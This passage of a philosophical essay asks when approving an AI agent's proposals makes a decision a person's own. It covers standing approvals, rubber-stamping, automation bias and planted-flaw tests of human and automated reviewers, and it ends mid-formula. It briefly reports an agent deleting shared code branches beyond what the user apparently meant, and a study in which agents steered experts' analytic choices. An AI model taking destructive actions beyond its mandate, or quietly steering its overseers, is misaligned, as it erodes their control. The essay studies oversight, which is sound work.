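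If the user later overrides a block, she has to name the action and what makes it dangerous. Her approval covers only that action unless she says it is a standing approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar restriction for its coding agent, Codex, in which an override covers one retry of the exact action that the reviewing model denied. But Codex may also suggest a standing rule, which OpenAI tells users to review carefully before accepting. Codex then drafts the class as well as the actions in it, which gives it an agenda setter's power over both.

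Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a technical standard for purchases by AI agents, a user who is present approves one exact purchase. If she will be away, she instead approves a set of limits, and the agent chooses a purchase within them. The standard recommends that approval of limits expire as soon as the task allows, and forbids the agent to use it for several different purchases.

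### Deciding on a policy

Bratman's *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) treats forming plans and policies in advance as central to human agency. Suppose a man who is often tempted by a second glass of wine at dinner decides to have only one each night. On Tuesday he puts the bottle away after one glass without deliberating. It would still be odd to say that stopping wasn't his decision. If Bratman is right about policies, the man's policy may represent him better than what he happens to want on Tuesday.

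A defender of standing authorization can argue that a decision may be a person's own even if she never sees the case. When she adopts a policy for reasons she accepts, those reasons and the facts of the case explain the outcome. If a decision is hers when her own standards explain why it went one way and not another, then it is hers whether she applies the policy herself or has an AI system do it.

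Approving a class of actions may even give the officer more ownership than approving the actions one at a time. In the afternoon refusal, she couldn't see the system's standard. If the agency had asked her to authorise a rule for refusing people who leave two jobs within a year, she would have seen the standard at once and rejected it.

Ulysses contracts are perhaps the best case for this view. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. Some people with bipolar disorder similarly write an instruction asking doctors to treat them during a manic episode even if they refuse at the time. A woman who writes one has usually been through such an episode, so she knows fairly well what she is authorising. Her doctors still have to judge whether this episode is the kind she described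 and whether her refusal is only a symptom. If both are true, treating her expresses what she thinks worth doing.

A general power of attorney is much weaker evidence of what someone thinks. If a man gives his niece authority over all his property and she sells his house, the sale can bind him. But he chose her because he trusts her, which would have been just as true if she had kept the house. He owns the decision to put her in charge, but we can't infer from it that he decided to sell.

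### Cases the person never considered

Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, describes an employer who tells her assistant to make a wide range of decisions, including important ones. The assistant doesn't wrong her by making them, but Slater thinks she may still feel that something is missing because she hasn't made them herself, even if she would have made the same ones. He argues that people can authorise a decision only if they are sufficiently informed about it. He also describes a society that votes once to let an AI system make all its laws. He thinks the society gives up some of its autonomy even if every law is one the citizens would have wanted.

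Both of Slater's examples involve authority over nearly everything, so they resemble the power of attorney more than the wine policy. Not having considered a case can't be enough to make the decision somebody else's, because people don't consider most of what they do by habit either. It matters more that classes include actions nobody foresaw. Anthropic gives the example of a user who told an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent found branches on the shared server that fitted a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, imagine a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover.

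People who apply their own policies run into unforeseen cases too, but they can notice them. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman says that people with limited time need plans that resist reconsideration, and that they often leave a plan alone out of habit rather than after fresh deliberation. He also wants to avoid a version of what J. J. C. Smart called "rule-worship", keeping to a rule even when breaking it would plainly be better. A sensible person therefore applies her policy with a sense of when to reconsider it.

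That sense doesn't automatically pass to whoever applies the policy for her. Suppose the woman has told her assistant to accept any job by the sea that pays above a certain amount. A suitable offer arrives in the week her father goes into hospital, and the assistant accepts it. If she had opened the letter herself, she would have waited. She adopted the policy and the job fits it, but the things she cares about, taken together, would have led her to make an exception. So the policy doesn't make this acceptance hers, though it would have in an ordinary week.

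She is still better placed than if she had set her assistant to send whatever she ignored, because this policy is based on her own reasons for accepting most jobs of a certain kind. The policy's weakness is that she adopted it to avoid looking at each case, but somebody has to look at each case to know whether it is ordinary.

### Broad consent to medical research

Medical ethicists have argued about a similar problem for decades. A biobank stores blood, tissue and health data for studies that nobody has designed yet. It can't tell donors exactly what they are agreeing to, so it often asks for broad consent, which covers a general category of future research.

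Critics such as Björn Hofmann object that the broader a consent is, the less information it can rest on, so calling it informed weakens the idea of informed consent. Mats Hansson and colleagues argued in *The Lancet Oncology* in 2006 that broad consent is acceptable if the biobank protects donors' data, donors can withdraw, and an ethics board approves each new study. These safeguards protect donors, but an ethics board judges whether a study is acceptable, not whether a particular donor would want to take part.

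Mark Sheehan replies more directly in *Can Broad Consent be Informed Consent?* (2011), arguing that broad and specific consent are the same kind of consent to different kinds of choice. A donor who agrees to let others decide which studies to run needs to understand that choice, but she can understand it without knowing what the studies will be. This seems right about what she has agreed to. She then owns the decision to support research of that kind under that board, but it remains open whether she has decided to take part in a particular study, such as one on the genetics of aggression.

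A dispute in Arizona shows how much can depend on what an approval covers. From 1990, members of the Havasupai tribe gave blood to researchers at Arizona State University, understanding that it was for work on diabetes, which was common in the tribe. The consent form was broader and covered research into the causes of behavioural and medical disorders. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration, and the migration research conflicted with the tribe's account of its origins. The tribe sued, and in 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 and return the samples.

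Many of the donors objected to both the schizophrenia research, which the form's wording arguably covered, and the migration research, which it didn't. So a person can agree to a class of actions without having in mind everything its wording covers. American research rules now require a broad consent form to describe the types of research well enough that a reasonable person would expect the consent to permit them. That protects donors from surprising uses, though a use that most people would expect can still surprise a particular donor.

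Some researchers propose dynamic consent instead, in which donors follow new studies online and can change their choices as they go. Kristin Solum Steinsbekk and colleagues argued in 2013 that this puts too much responsibility on donors, and that broad consent with good ethical review and regular information is better. Their worry applies to AI agents too. If an assistant asked the woman about every study, purchase and invitation, she would again have to approve each one.

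### Clemency by category

In the last weeks of his presidency, Joe Biden shortened the sentences of thousands of people by category. He did this in December 2024 for nearly 1,500 people who had spent at least a year in home confinement under a pandemic-era law, and in January 2025 for nearly 2,500 people whom the White House described as nonviolent drug offenders. Staff signed many of the clemency documents with an autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature.

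Donald Trump declared in March 2025 that some of Biden's pardons were void because an autopen had signed them. His memorandum of 4 June, *Reviewing Certain Presidential Actions*, ordered an investigation into whether aides had used the machine to exercise powers that only the president holds. Biden said in a statement the same day, "I made the decisions during my presidency."

In July, Biden told the *New York Times* that he had made every clemency decision. He and his aides confirmed that he hadn't approved each name in the large categories. He had discussed possible criteria at length and approved the standards staff would use. According to the newspaper, prison officials then sent new information about individual prisoners, which led to small changes to the list, and staff waited for the final version before using the autopen.

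The Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee concluded in October that actions signed by autopen should be void unless written approval from the time could be traced to Biden's own consent. The committee's senior Democrat, Robert Garcia, replied that the officials who testified had said Biden fully carried out his duties.

Signing by machine matters little to whose decision it is. In 2005 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that a president may have someone else put his signature on a bill, but said it was not suggesting that he could delegate the decision to approve the bill. Whether Biden approved the criteria at all is a question of fact, and the two parties disagree about whether the records are good enough to settle it. If he did approve them, the philosophical question is what he decided by doing so.

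Presidents have pardoned by category before. In 1977 Jimmy Carter pardoned people who had broken the draft laws during the Vietnam War, without naming them. He didn't decide each man's case and didn't need to, because he thought the whole group should go free. Biden could say the same group reasoning applied to people who had spent a year at home without trouble.

The December list included Michael Conahan, a former Pennsylvania judge imprisoned for his part in a scheme that took money from the builder and owner of juvenile detention centres to which his court sent children. If Biden thought a person's original crime shouldn't matter after a year in home confinement, his reasons cover Conahan, and he can fairly say he decided to include people like Conahan. If it had never occurred to him that such a person could be on the list, his claim to have decided on this commutation is much weaker.

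It also matters how vague the criteria are, because whoever applies a vague criterion makes part of the decision. Anyone with the records can check whether a prisoner has spent a year at home, but "nonviolent" is harder to apply. The day after the January commutations, Bradley Weinsheimer, a senior career lawyer at the Justice Department, told the White House that it was untrue, or at least misleading, to describe the recipients as nonviolent.

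### Conveying a policy to an agent

A person with a clear policy may still be unable to put it into words. Ellis and Huang tested this between February and April 2026 with 267 American adults, who chose between pairs of lotteries. After 13 choices, each participant wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar problems, with a chance that its choices would determine their bonus. Participants then made 13 new choices themselves. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, tried to predict the new choices from the person's instructions, and another tried to do so from the first 13 choices.

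The agent with the instructions was right 71 percent of the time, and the agent with the past choices 74 percent. An agent that knew nothing about the person was right 65 percent of the time, so the instructions added only about six percentage points. An agent given two past choices did as well as the one given instructions, as long as the choices weren't easy ones. When Claude wrote the instructions from a person's first 13 choices, an agent following them was right 73 percent of the time. Words could therefore convey these preferences about as well as choices could, but the participants had trouble finding the right words.

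Participants also had trouble knowing which method suited them. Past choices worked better for 46 percent of them and instructions for 28 percent, while the two worked equally well for the rest. Among those who did better with one method, 56 percent chose the better agent to act for them, which was not significantly better than guessing.

The same written authorization can also, in effect, approve different policies depending on which model the agent runs on. When agents had both instructions and past choices to go on, and the two pointed to different lotteries, agents running on Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time, while those running on GPT-5.4 did so only 49 percent of the time.

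The experiment used choices between small gambles, and people may be better at describing what sort of job they want. A mismatch between someone's instructions and choices doesn't always mean that the instructions were wrong. The man with the wine policy could write "one glass" and then pour a second. An agent that had learned from his past dinners would predict the second glass more accurately, but it would ignore the policy he had adopted. Still, the experiment suggests that a person who authorises a class of actions in her own words should also look at some examples of what the agent will do with those words.

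### Testing a class at the claims desk

Suppose the agency asks the officer to authorise three kinds of draft in advance: renewals for claimants whose circumstances haven't changed, refusals for claimants whose income is above the limit, and refusals that the system marks as "high confidence".

She should be able to predict what a class will contain. The agency could show her 50 past drafts from each class and see whether any surprise her. She can probably predict the renewals and most of the income refusals, because she knows what puts a draft in those classes. The only thing she can assess that the "high confidence" refusals share is the system's confidence rating, and the afternoon refusal might have been one of them. If she authorised that class, she would own the decision to trust the system, just as the man who put his niece in charge of his property owned the decision to trust her.

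It also matters whether mistakes can be corrected. If the agency wrongly renews a claim, it can stop the payments, although reclaiming the money may be hard on the claimant. A claimant it wrongly refuses may lose her home before an appeal succeeds. If the officer sees a result while she can still change it, she can adopt or reject it, as the woman did with her letter on Saturday. The agency could allow this for income refusals by holding each one for a week and telling both the officer and the claimant.

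An authorization should also expire unless the officer renews it, since rents, rules and her own opinions change. Even a boundary that a user states to Claude Code in conversation can be lost when the program shortens a long session, unless the user has saved it as a rule. Before renewing, the officer should read some of the decisions made under her authorization. At 70 decisions a day, a month of 20 working days would produce about 1,400. If one in a hundred were wrong, a random sample of ten would have about a 90 percent chance of containing no mistakes. She would need to read around 70 to have an even chance of finding one.

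Review will therefore miss many exceptions, so the system must also be required to return them to the officer. One claimant's income might exceed the limit for a single month because his employer paid six months of overdue wages at once. The rule applies to him, but it is based on the assumption that people above the limit can support themselves, which may not be true of him. The officer can list such exceptions and tell the system to return any file that looks unlike the examples she saw. If it returns too few, decisions she would have changed go out under her authorization, and if it returns too many, she is back to three minutes per file.

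Auto mode includes a limited version of this duty. It goes back to asking the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. It also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. That may be sensible for editing code, but it would be a poor setting for benefit claims.

With these conditions in place, the officer could own the renewals that go out without her reading them. If she accepts the agency's class only because her supervisor expects her to, her position is no better than when she approved a single draft for that reason, and it now applies to 1,400 renewals a month. If the managers adopt the class without asking her, the policy is theirs, even if her name is still at the bottom of the letters.

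## When approval becomes a rubber stamp

The officer's name is on the letter whether she studied the file or read only the first line. If she approved the letter without forming her own judgment, she rubber-stamped it. Nobody else can see whether she formed one, so an agency has to infer it from what it can record. The number of drafts she approves is easiest to record, but the agency can infer little from it.

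### Why a high approval rate proves little

Suppose 6 of the 120 drafts in a shift are wrong. An officer who judged every file perfectly would approve 114, or 95 percent. An officer who read nothing would approve all 120. A third officer, who reversed six files at random to look attentive, would match the perfect officer's 95 percent and usually catch none of the errors. As the system improves, careful and careless officers become harder to tell apart by their approval rates. If only one draft were wrong, the perfect officer would approve 119 and the officer who read nothing would approve 120.

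Users of Claude Code approve more than nine in ten of its prompts. That doesn't show that they approve without thinking, because people who consider each proposal carefully would also approve most of them if the proposals were good.

Other evidence better shows whether approval has become a rubber stamp. If the officer spends too little time on a file to read it, she can't have judged it. If she approves drafts with planted errors, she probably isn't checking for errors of that kind. And if she would approve a refusal as readily as a grant for the same claimant, her approval doesn't depend on what the draft decides.

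### Too little time to judge

Some approvals are made too quickly for anyone to have judged the case. Beyond that minimum, the time an officer spends doesn't show whether they made a judgment. An experienced officer may need only ten seconds to see that an income is above the limit, and a tired one can look at a page for three minutes without taking it in.

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program flagged requests for procedures that Cigna did not accept for the patient's diagnosis, and the doctors signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to do 50. At the claims officer's three minutes per file, the work would have taken 15,000 hours instead of about 100.

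Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the program was a simple code-matching tool that used no AI and helped the company pay doctors faster for common, cheap procedures. It also said the review took place after treatment, so the review did not deny anyone care.

These points matter to how much harm the process did, but they don't show that the doctors judged the claims. A better defence would be that Cigna made the decision when it chose which procedures to accept, and the doctors were only applying it. But the denials would then be the decisions of whoever wrote the list, and Cigna couldn't also present each denial as a doctor's judgment.

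People who have time to review one proposal may not have time to review them all. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes another finding from the study, that Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for a person. An approver who knows this may feel that every minute she spends reading holds up the work.

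Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests because there are so many of them. It is hard to measure in ordinary work because people also stop reading requests that have always been harmless, which may be sensible. Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argue that volume and speed leave reviewers to choose between rubber-stamping and handing the review to more AI agents. They also quote Anthropic's warning that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

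### Errors that people let through

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation without checking it properly. Researchers can measure it by deliberately including wrong recommendations. In a 2023 experiment in the journal *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main set, 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 percent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified 20 percent correctly and the most experienced 46 percent.

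Experience helped there, but it doesn't always. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the tool. Perhaps they looked less carefully at the areas it had left unmarked. The officer may also check less carefully when a summary lists no concerns.

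An AI suggestion can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian news article, reports five experiments by Chiara Marcoccia, Valerio Capraro and Walter Quattrociocchi with 3,132 participants. The questions were hard, participants could always answer "I don't know", and the AI's suggestions were deliberately wrong. People who saw the suggestions were much less likely to choose that answer. They were about a third as accurate as people without AI, but nearly twice as confident. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

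An experiment in which every suggestion is wrong shows how trust can lead to mistakes, but not how much it usually helps. Someone who relies on a system that is right 95 percent of the time may make fewer mistakes than she would alone, but she has judged the system rather than the proposal.

### A trial with no wrong answers

Many decisions that people approve, such as whether to move to another city, have no correct answer that an experimenter could use to detect a mistaken approval. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) tested whether experts defer to an AI agent on such decisions.

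*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes a study that recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, whose work is to estimate from data what difference a programme made. Each used Claude Code to analyse an advisory programme at a fictional farming cooperative and recommend what to do with it. The analysis required four decisions, each with two defensible options. For example, participants could measure crop yield per hectare or yield relative to operating costs.

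A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each of these decisions and for the final recommendation. Participants did not know this. The agent made the best honest case it could. It had instructions to change its position if the evidence contradicted it, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report.

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The rate ranged from 81 percent for which farms to assess to 92 percent for how to measure productivity, according to the Ukrainian news site Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*. If nobody chose an option *because* the agent had argued against it, about 72 of every 100 decisions would have depended on the coin toss. In the other 28, the participant would have chosen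 the same option regardless, and the coin matched that option half the time.

Some participants had already stated a preference before the agent argued for anything. Mediafax reports that they switched in 60 percent of cases when the agent favoured the other option, but in only 6 percent when it agreed with them.

The trial compared agents that leaned one way with agents that leaned the other, so it can't show how participants would have divided with a neutral agent. Another 11 analysts worked without an agent, but they had chosen to and were less experienced on average, so they were not a proper control group. Six of the 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used an agent. This is weak evidence that the agents improved the work, but it is a reason not to assume that deferring to them was foolish.

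The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the programme to all farms, 54 percent of participants recommended this, compared with 36 percent when it did not. In the main analysis, this difference could have been due to chance. By that stage participants had their own estimates to go on, but the coin had already influenced how they calculated them. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leans on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to extend or end the programme. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 percent of the time.

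Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and slightly more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. According to Obozrevatel, the agent influenced people who thought the recommendation was mainly their own about as much as it influenced those who credited the agent.

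TecnoAndroid objects that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument doesn't mean giving up one's intellectual autonomy. This is fair, because the agents were honest and the options were reasonable. The researchers had also made the agents favor one side more strongly than they ordinarily would. But participants mostly heard a good case for one side, and a judge who hears only the plaintiff can be sincerely persuaded every time. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along.

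### Experts who denied being anchored

Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale found a similar gap in 1987 between what influenced people's judgments and what people said had influenced them. They had estate agents and students visit a house in Tucson and estimate its value from a thick packet of information. The packets differed mainly in the asking price, which was $65,900 in some and $83,900 in others. The agents' estimates averaged $67,811 with the lower price and $75,190 with the higher one, a shift equal to 41 percent of the difference between the asking prices. For the students, the shift was 48 percent. Psychologists use the term anchoring when an initial number pulls later estimates towards it.

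The students admitted that the asking price had influenced them. The estate agents mostly denied it, according to The Transmitter, and said they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgment. They probably had thought about all of these, but people can think about the right things and still reach a conclusion that depends heavily on something else.

An agency therefore learns little by asking the officer whether she makes up her own mind. She may sincerely say that she does, list the facts she considered, and still be wrong about what settled the outcome. A draft award of £400 a month could affect her view of a fair amount, as the asking price affected the estate agents. She can't change the amount, but the anchor may keep her from noticing that it is too low.

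### Messages that people regret sending

These studies were all experiments, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar problems in ordinary use in *Who's in Charge?*, an automated analysis of 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai. They count someone as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgments do not reflect her own values, or her actions do not fit those values. In one of their examples, which resembles the claims officer's situation, someone who cares about a forest but is short of time asks an AI system to write a public comment about a plan to clear it. If the comment fails to express what she thinks, her values are intact but her action doesn't reflect them.

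Conversations with severe potential for this kind of harm were rare. The most common type, which could seriously distort a person's picture of reality, made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But some people asked the AI for complete romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges, seemingly sent them with little or no change, and returned for the next one. Others later regretted messages the AI had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

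That is close to what John Christman means by alienation, and it is some evidence that those messages didn't express what the senders wanted to say. It isn't conclusive, because people also disown messages they meant at the time if the reaction is bad. Sharma and colleagues could also rarely see what users did after a conversation, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, not how often it happened.

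In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. So a person's satisfaction with a draft is not good evidence that she has thought about it. The woman with the job offer might rate her assistant's letter highly because it spared her an uncomfortable evening of deciding.

### The moral crumple zone

When an approval goes wrong, people tend to blame the approver, who becomes a moral crumple zone. Elish took the term from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In this analogy, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

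One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. An indicator light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. They then reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, worsening the accident. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the plane into a stall and never recovered. In both cases, she argues, the focus on human error drew attention away from systems that had given the operators misleading information or too little practice.

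The same pattern appeared after a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the self-driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the self-driving system was in control. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down and saw Herzberg about a second before the crash.

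The board gave Vasquez's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate safety practices, including its failure to address operator complacency, as contributing factors. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Her lawyers said she had been reading work messages and the television show on her phone was only playing in the background.

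Vasquez was partly at fault, because it was her job to watch the road and she could have been watching it. But Uber had given one person the task of staying alert, hour after hour, in a car that seldom needed her, and people are bad at that. Elish's idea still applies if Vasquez was partly to blame, as long as others should have shared the blame. Like the officer who went home early, she could be to blame without owning the outcome, since nobody would say she decided to run Herzberg down.

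The officer who approved the afternoon refusal resembles the people in Elish's cases more than Vasquez did, because the officer read the summary and it left out what mattered.

Ben Green thinks rules requiring human oversight often create this problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. If he is right, requiring the officer's approval does little to protect claimants, but it lets the agency tell critics that a human makes the final decision, and so gain acceptance for a system that would otherwise be hard to defend.

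Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before they adopt the system. Poor results under existing arrangements do not show that oversight must fail under better ones, as his opponents can point out. His proposal allows for this, because an agency with a better arrangement could meet these requirements. But he rules out relying on an officer's approval without checking whether it does any good.

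### What an approver needs

Sarah Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). The person overseeing the system must have enough causal power over it and its effects, adequate access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

The officer has some causal power because she can reverse a refusal, but she can't correct an amount. Her access to information is poor when the summary leaves out what mattered. Self-control becomes harder towards the end of a six-hour shift. And if she mainly wants to avoid her supervisor's questions, her intentions don't fit the role, however alert she is. She could then still rubber-stamp proposals even if the agency gave her a perfect summary and twice as much time.

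Defenders of approval can say these are design faults, and some are easy to fix. The agency could show how heavily each fact counted and stop questioning reversals more closely than approvals. It could also make her record a provisional view before she sees the draft. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested such measures in 2021, including making people wait for an AI's suggestion or decide first. With these measures, people relied less on wrong suggestions than when they just saw the suggestion with an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that wants satisfied users has a reason not to adopt them.

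A system can also ask people what they make of their own thinking before suggesting where to go next. In *Why This and Not That?* (2026), an agent pointed out which aspects of a decision its users had been dwelling on. They then chose the same next step as the agent's default in 105 of 232 cases, or 45 percent. Their choice depended partly on how they explained the pattern. Someone who thought she had become too absorbed in one side of the question tended to look at the other, while someone who had focused on it deliberately more often continued. We can't compare the 45 percent directly with the 86 percent in the trial, because the tasks were so different and users were choosing what to think about, not approving an answer. But the result suggests that people don't follow an AI's lead under every design.

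### Testing approvers with planted flaws

An agency can test whether a design works. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies deliberately insert flawed proposals among those their staff must authorise, such as proposals to release a new model, and report what share the staff override. A low share could mean that people are rubber-stamping. They write that "Formal human authorization may not guarantee a human decision", which echoes the economists' distinction between formal and real authority.

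Other fields already use such tests. The US Transportation Security Administration adds images of fake weapons to its screeners' X-ray displays. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose contents only the testers know. Apollo has planted failures to test the automated reviewers in Claude Code and Codex, but according to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review the work after them.

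A test of how well someone reviews proposals should measure how often they override sound proposals as well as flawed ones. Suppose the agency plants ten bad refusals among the officer's files and she reverses eight. If she also reverses most of the sound refusals, those eight reversals don't show that she can tell the two apart. The agency also needs to plant more than ten files, because an officer who catches eight of ten might have a true detection rate anywhere from under 50% to nearly 100%.

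The results may also overstate how well reviewers perform. Pistillo and colleagues note that reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. Planting flaws also makes them more common, which makes people better at finding them. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for a tool missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did.

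The method also requires a flaw to plant. It would not have exposed the deference in the trial with the farming cooperative, because both options were defensible. For choices like those, the agency could take old borderline files and toss a coin, as the trial did, to decide whether the system drafts a grant or a refusal, with honest reasons either way. It could then see how often the officer's verdict follows the draft, without sending any letters. If she approves the grants and the refusals equally often, the draft is deciding borderline cases instead of her.

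### What this means for endorsement

These findings do not refute the endorsement view, which never held that approval alone makes a decision your own. It correctly implies that a doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds does not own them. But the findings make the view much harder to apply, because high approval rates, satisfaction, a sincere feeling of ownership and even a good explanation afterwards can all occur when the proposer determined the decision.

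The trial also exposes a weakness in one way of telling endorsement from acquiescence, which was to ask whether a person's reasons would have supported the opposite draft equally well. The participants pass this test, because an argument for measuring yield per hectare is not an argument for dividing yield by costs. But their reasons fitted the option because the agent had supplied both. If the coin had landed the other way, most of them would probably have chosen the other measure and given the agent's argument for that instead.

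Frankfurt could reply that it doesn't matter where a reason came from, and this is partly right. A participant who understood the agent's argument and found it sound by her own professional standards owns the judgment that the option was good enough. Presumably she would have refused a plainly bad one. But the other option would also have met her standards, so they do not explain why she chose this one. To own that part of the decision, she would have had to compare the two herself.

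The same applies to the woman with the job offer. Suppose her assistant had instead drafted a warm letter declining the post, with a paragraph about her father, and she would have agreed with every word and approved it. If she would have approved whichever letter came first, she has judged only that the letter was fit to send and has not yet decided where to live. Deciding doesn't require her to be immune to good arguments, and she might have weighed both options and still been open to a better case for staying.

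## How much contribution is enough: degrees and thresholds

If the woman has judged only that her letter is fit to send, we might say she partly owns the decision to move. This suggests that ownership comes in degrees. If so, it might be possible to measure it and say how much a person needs before a decision counts as hers.

Computer scientists and engineers have proposed exact ways to measure how responsible each person or machine is for an outcome. These methods measure causal contribution, not ownership. But doubts about whether approving a decision makes it your own arise largely because the approver seems to contribute so little, so it is useful to work out how much she contributes on each measure.

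### Counting what would have had to change

If Mr. B beats Mr. G by 11 votes to 0, each of his voters helped to cause the victory, but each seems less responsible for it than if he had won 6–5. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, capture this by defining a person's degree of responsibility as

1/(k + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for the outcome to depend on what she did. At 6–5, any of the winner's voters could have changed the result alone, so *k* is 0 and each has degree 1. At 11–0, five other people would have had to switch sides first, so each voter has degree 1/6. Anyone who did not help to cause the outcome has degree 0.

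The acceptance letter needed both the assistant's draft and the woman's tap to go out, so *k* is 0 for each of them, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. Degrees of responsibility do not have to add up to 1.

This is a sensible measure of who could have made a difference, but far too many people score 1. The supervisor who could have pulled the afternoon refusal but never looked at it scores 1. Under the opt-out design, the woman who was on a long flight when her letter went out also scores 1.

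Chockler and Halpern account for ignorance with a separate measure, the degree of blame. This is the degree of responsibility a person should expect to have, given what she thought possible before she acted. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, but nobody knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

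If the officer believes that one draft in 20 is wrong and approves a refusal without reading it, her degree of blame for wrongly refusing the claimant is 1/20. But Chockler and Halpern also allow us to calculate blame from what a person should have known. If opening the file would have shown her that the refusal was wrong, and opening files is her job, her degree of blame is close to 1.

That makes the measure more useful for deciding whom to blame, but it still leaves out what she wanted or valued. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that they don't account for intentions or the alternatives a person had, and that moral questions seem to need both.

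### Dividing the outcome into shares

Another approach treats responsibility as a fixed whole and divides it. The usual tool is the Shapley value, which economists devised to share out a surplus that several producers had made together. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) applies it to responsibility. Imagine the parties joining one at a time, in every possible order, and give each party the average of the difference it makes when it joins. For party *i* among *n* parties, that is

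φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [g(C ∪ {i}) − g(C)].

The sum covers every group *C* that doesn't include *i*. For the letter, *g* is 1 if a group can get it sent and 0 if it can't. The factorials give the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of *C* join before *i*.

Two parties can join in only two orders. In either order, nothing happens until the second one joins, so the second makes all the difference. The woman and the assistant each come second once, so each gets one half.

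The two measures can also disagree about who matters more. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) explains that the degree of responsibility depends on the smallest set of changes that would have made a party decisive, not on the number of such sets. The Shapley value averages a party's contribution over all the groups it could join. Suppose a system writes a draft, which an agency sends if either of two officers approves it, and both do. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, the system has degree 1 and each officer 1/2. The Shapley value gives the system 2/3 and each officer 1/6, because the draft can't be sent without the system but could be sent without either one of the officers.

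The Shapley value is an awkward measure of ownership because a person's share depends on how we count the others. If one program gathers the facts about the job and a second drafts the letter, and the letter needs both, the woman's share falls from one half to one third, even though she has read the same letter and given it the same thought. Her share is also the same whether she spent the weekend thinking about the move or tapped "approve" to clear her inbox.

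### The share of uncertainty

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, object that 1/(k + 1) describes a single outcome that has already happened, while people who design systems need to know how much an operator will contribute on average. They measure this with entropy, which expresses in bits how hard an outcome is to predict:

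H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and *p* is the probability of each. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certainty has 0. If *Y* is the automation's output and *Z* is what finally happens, the human share is

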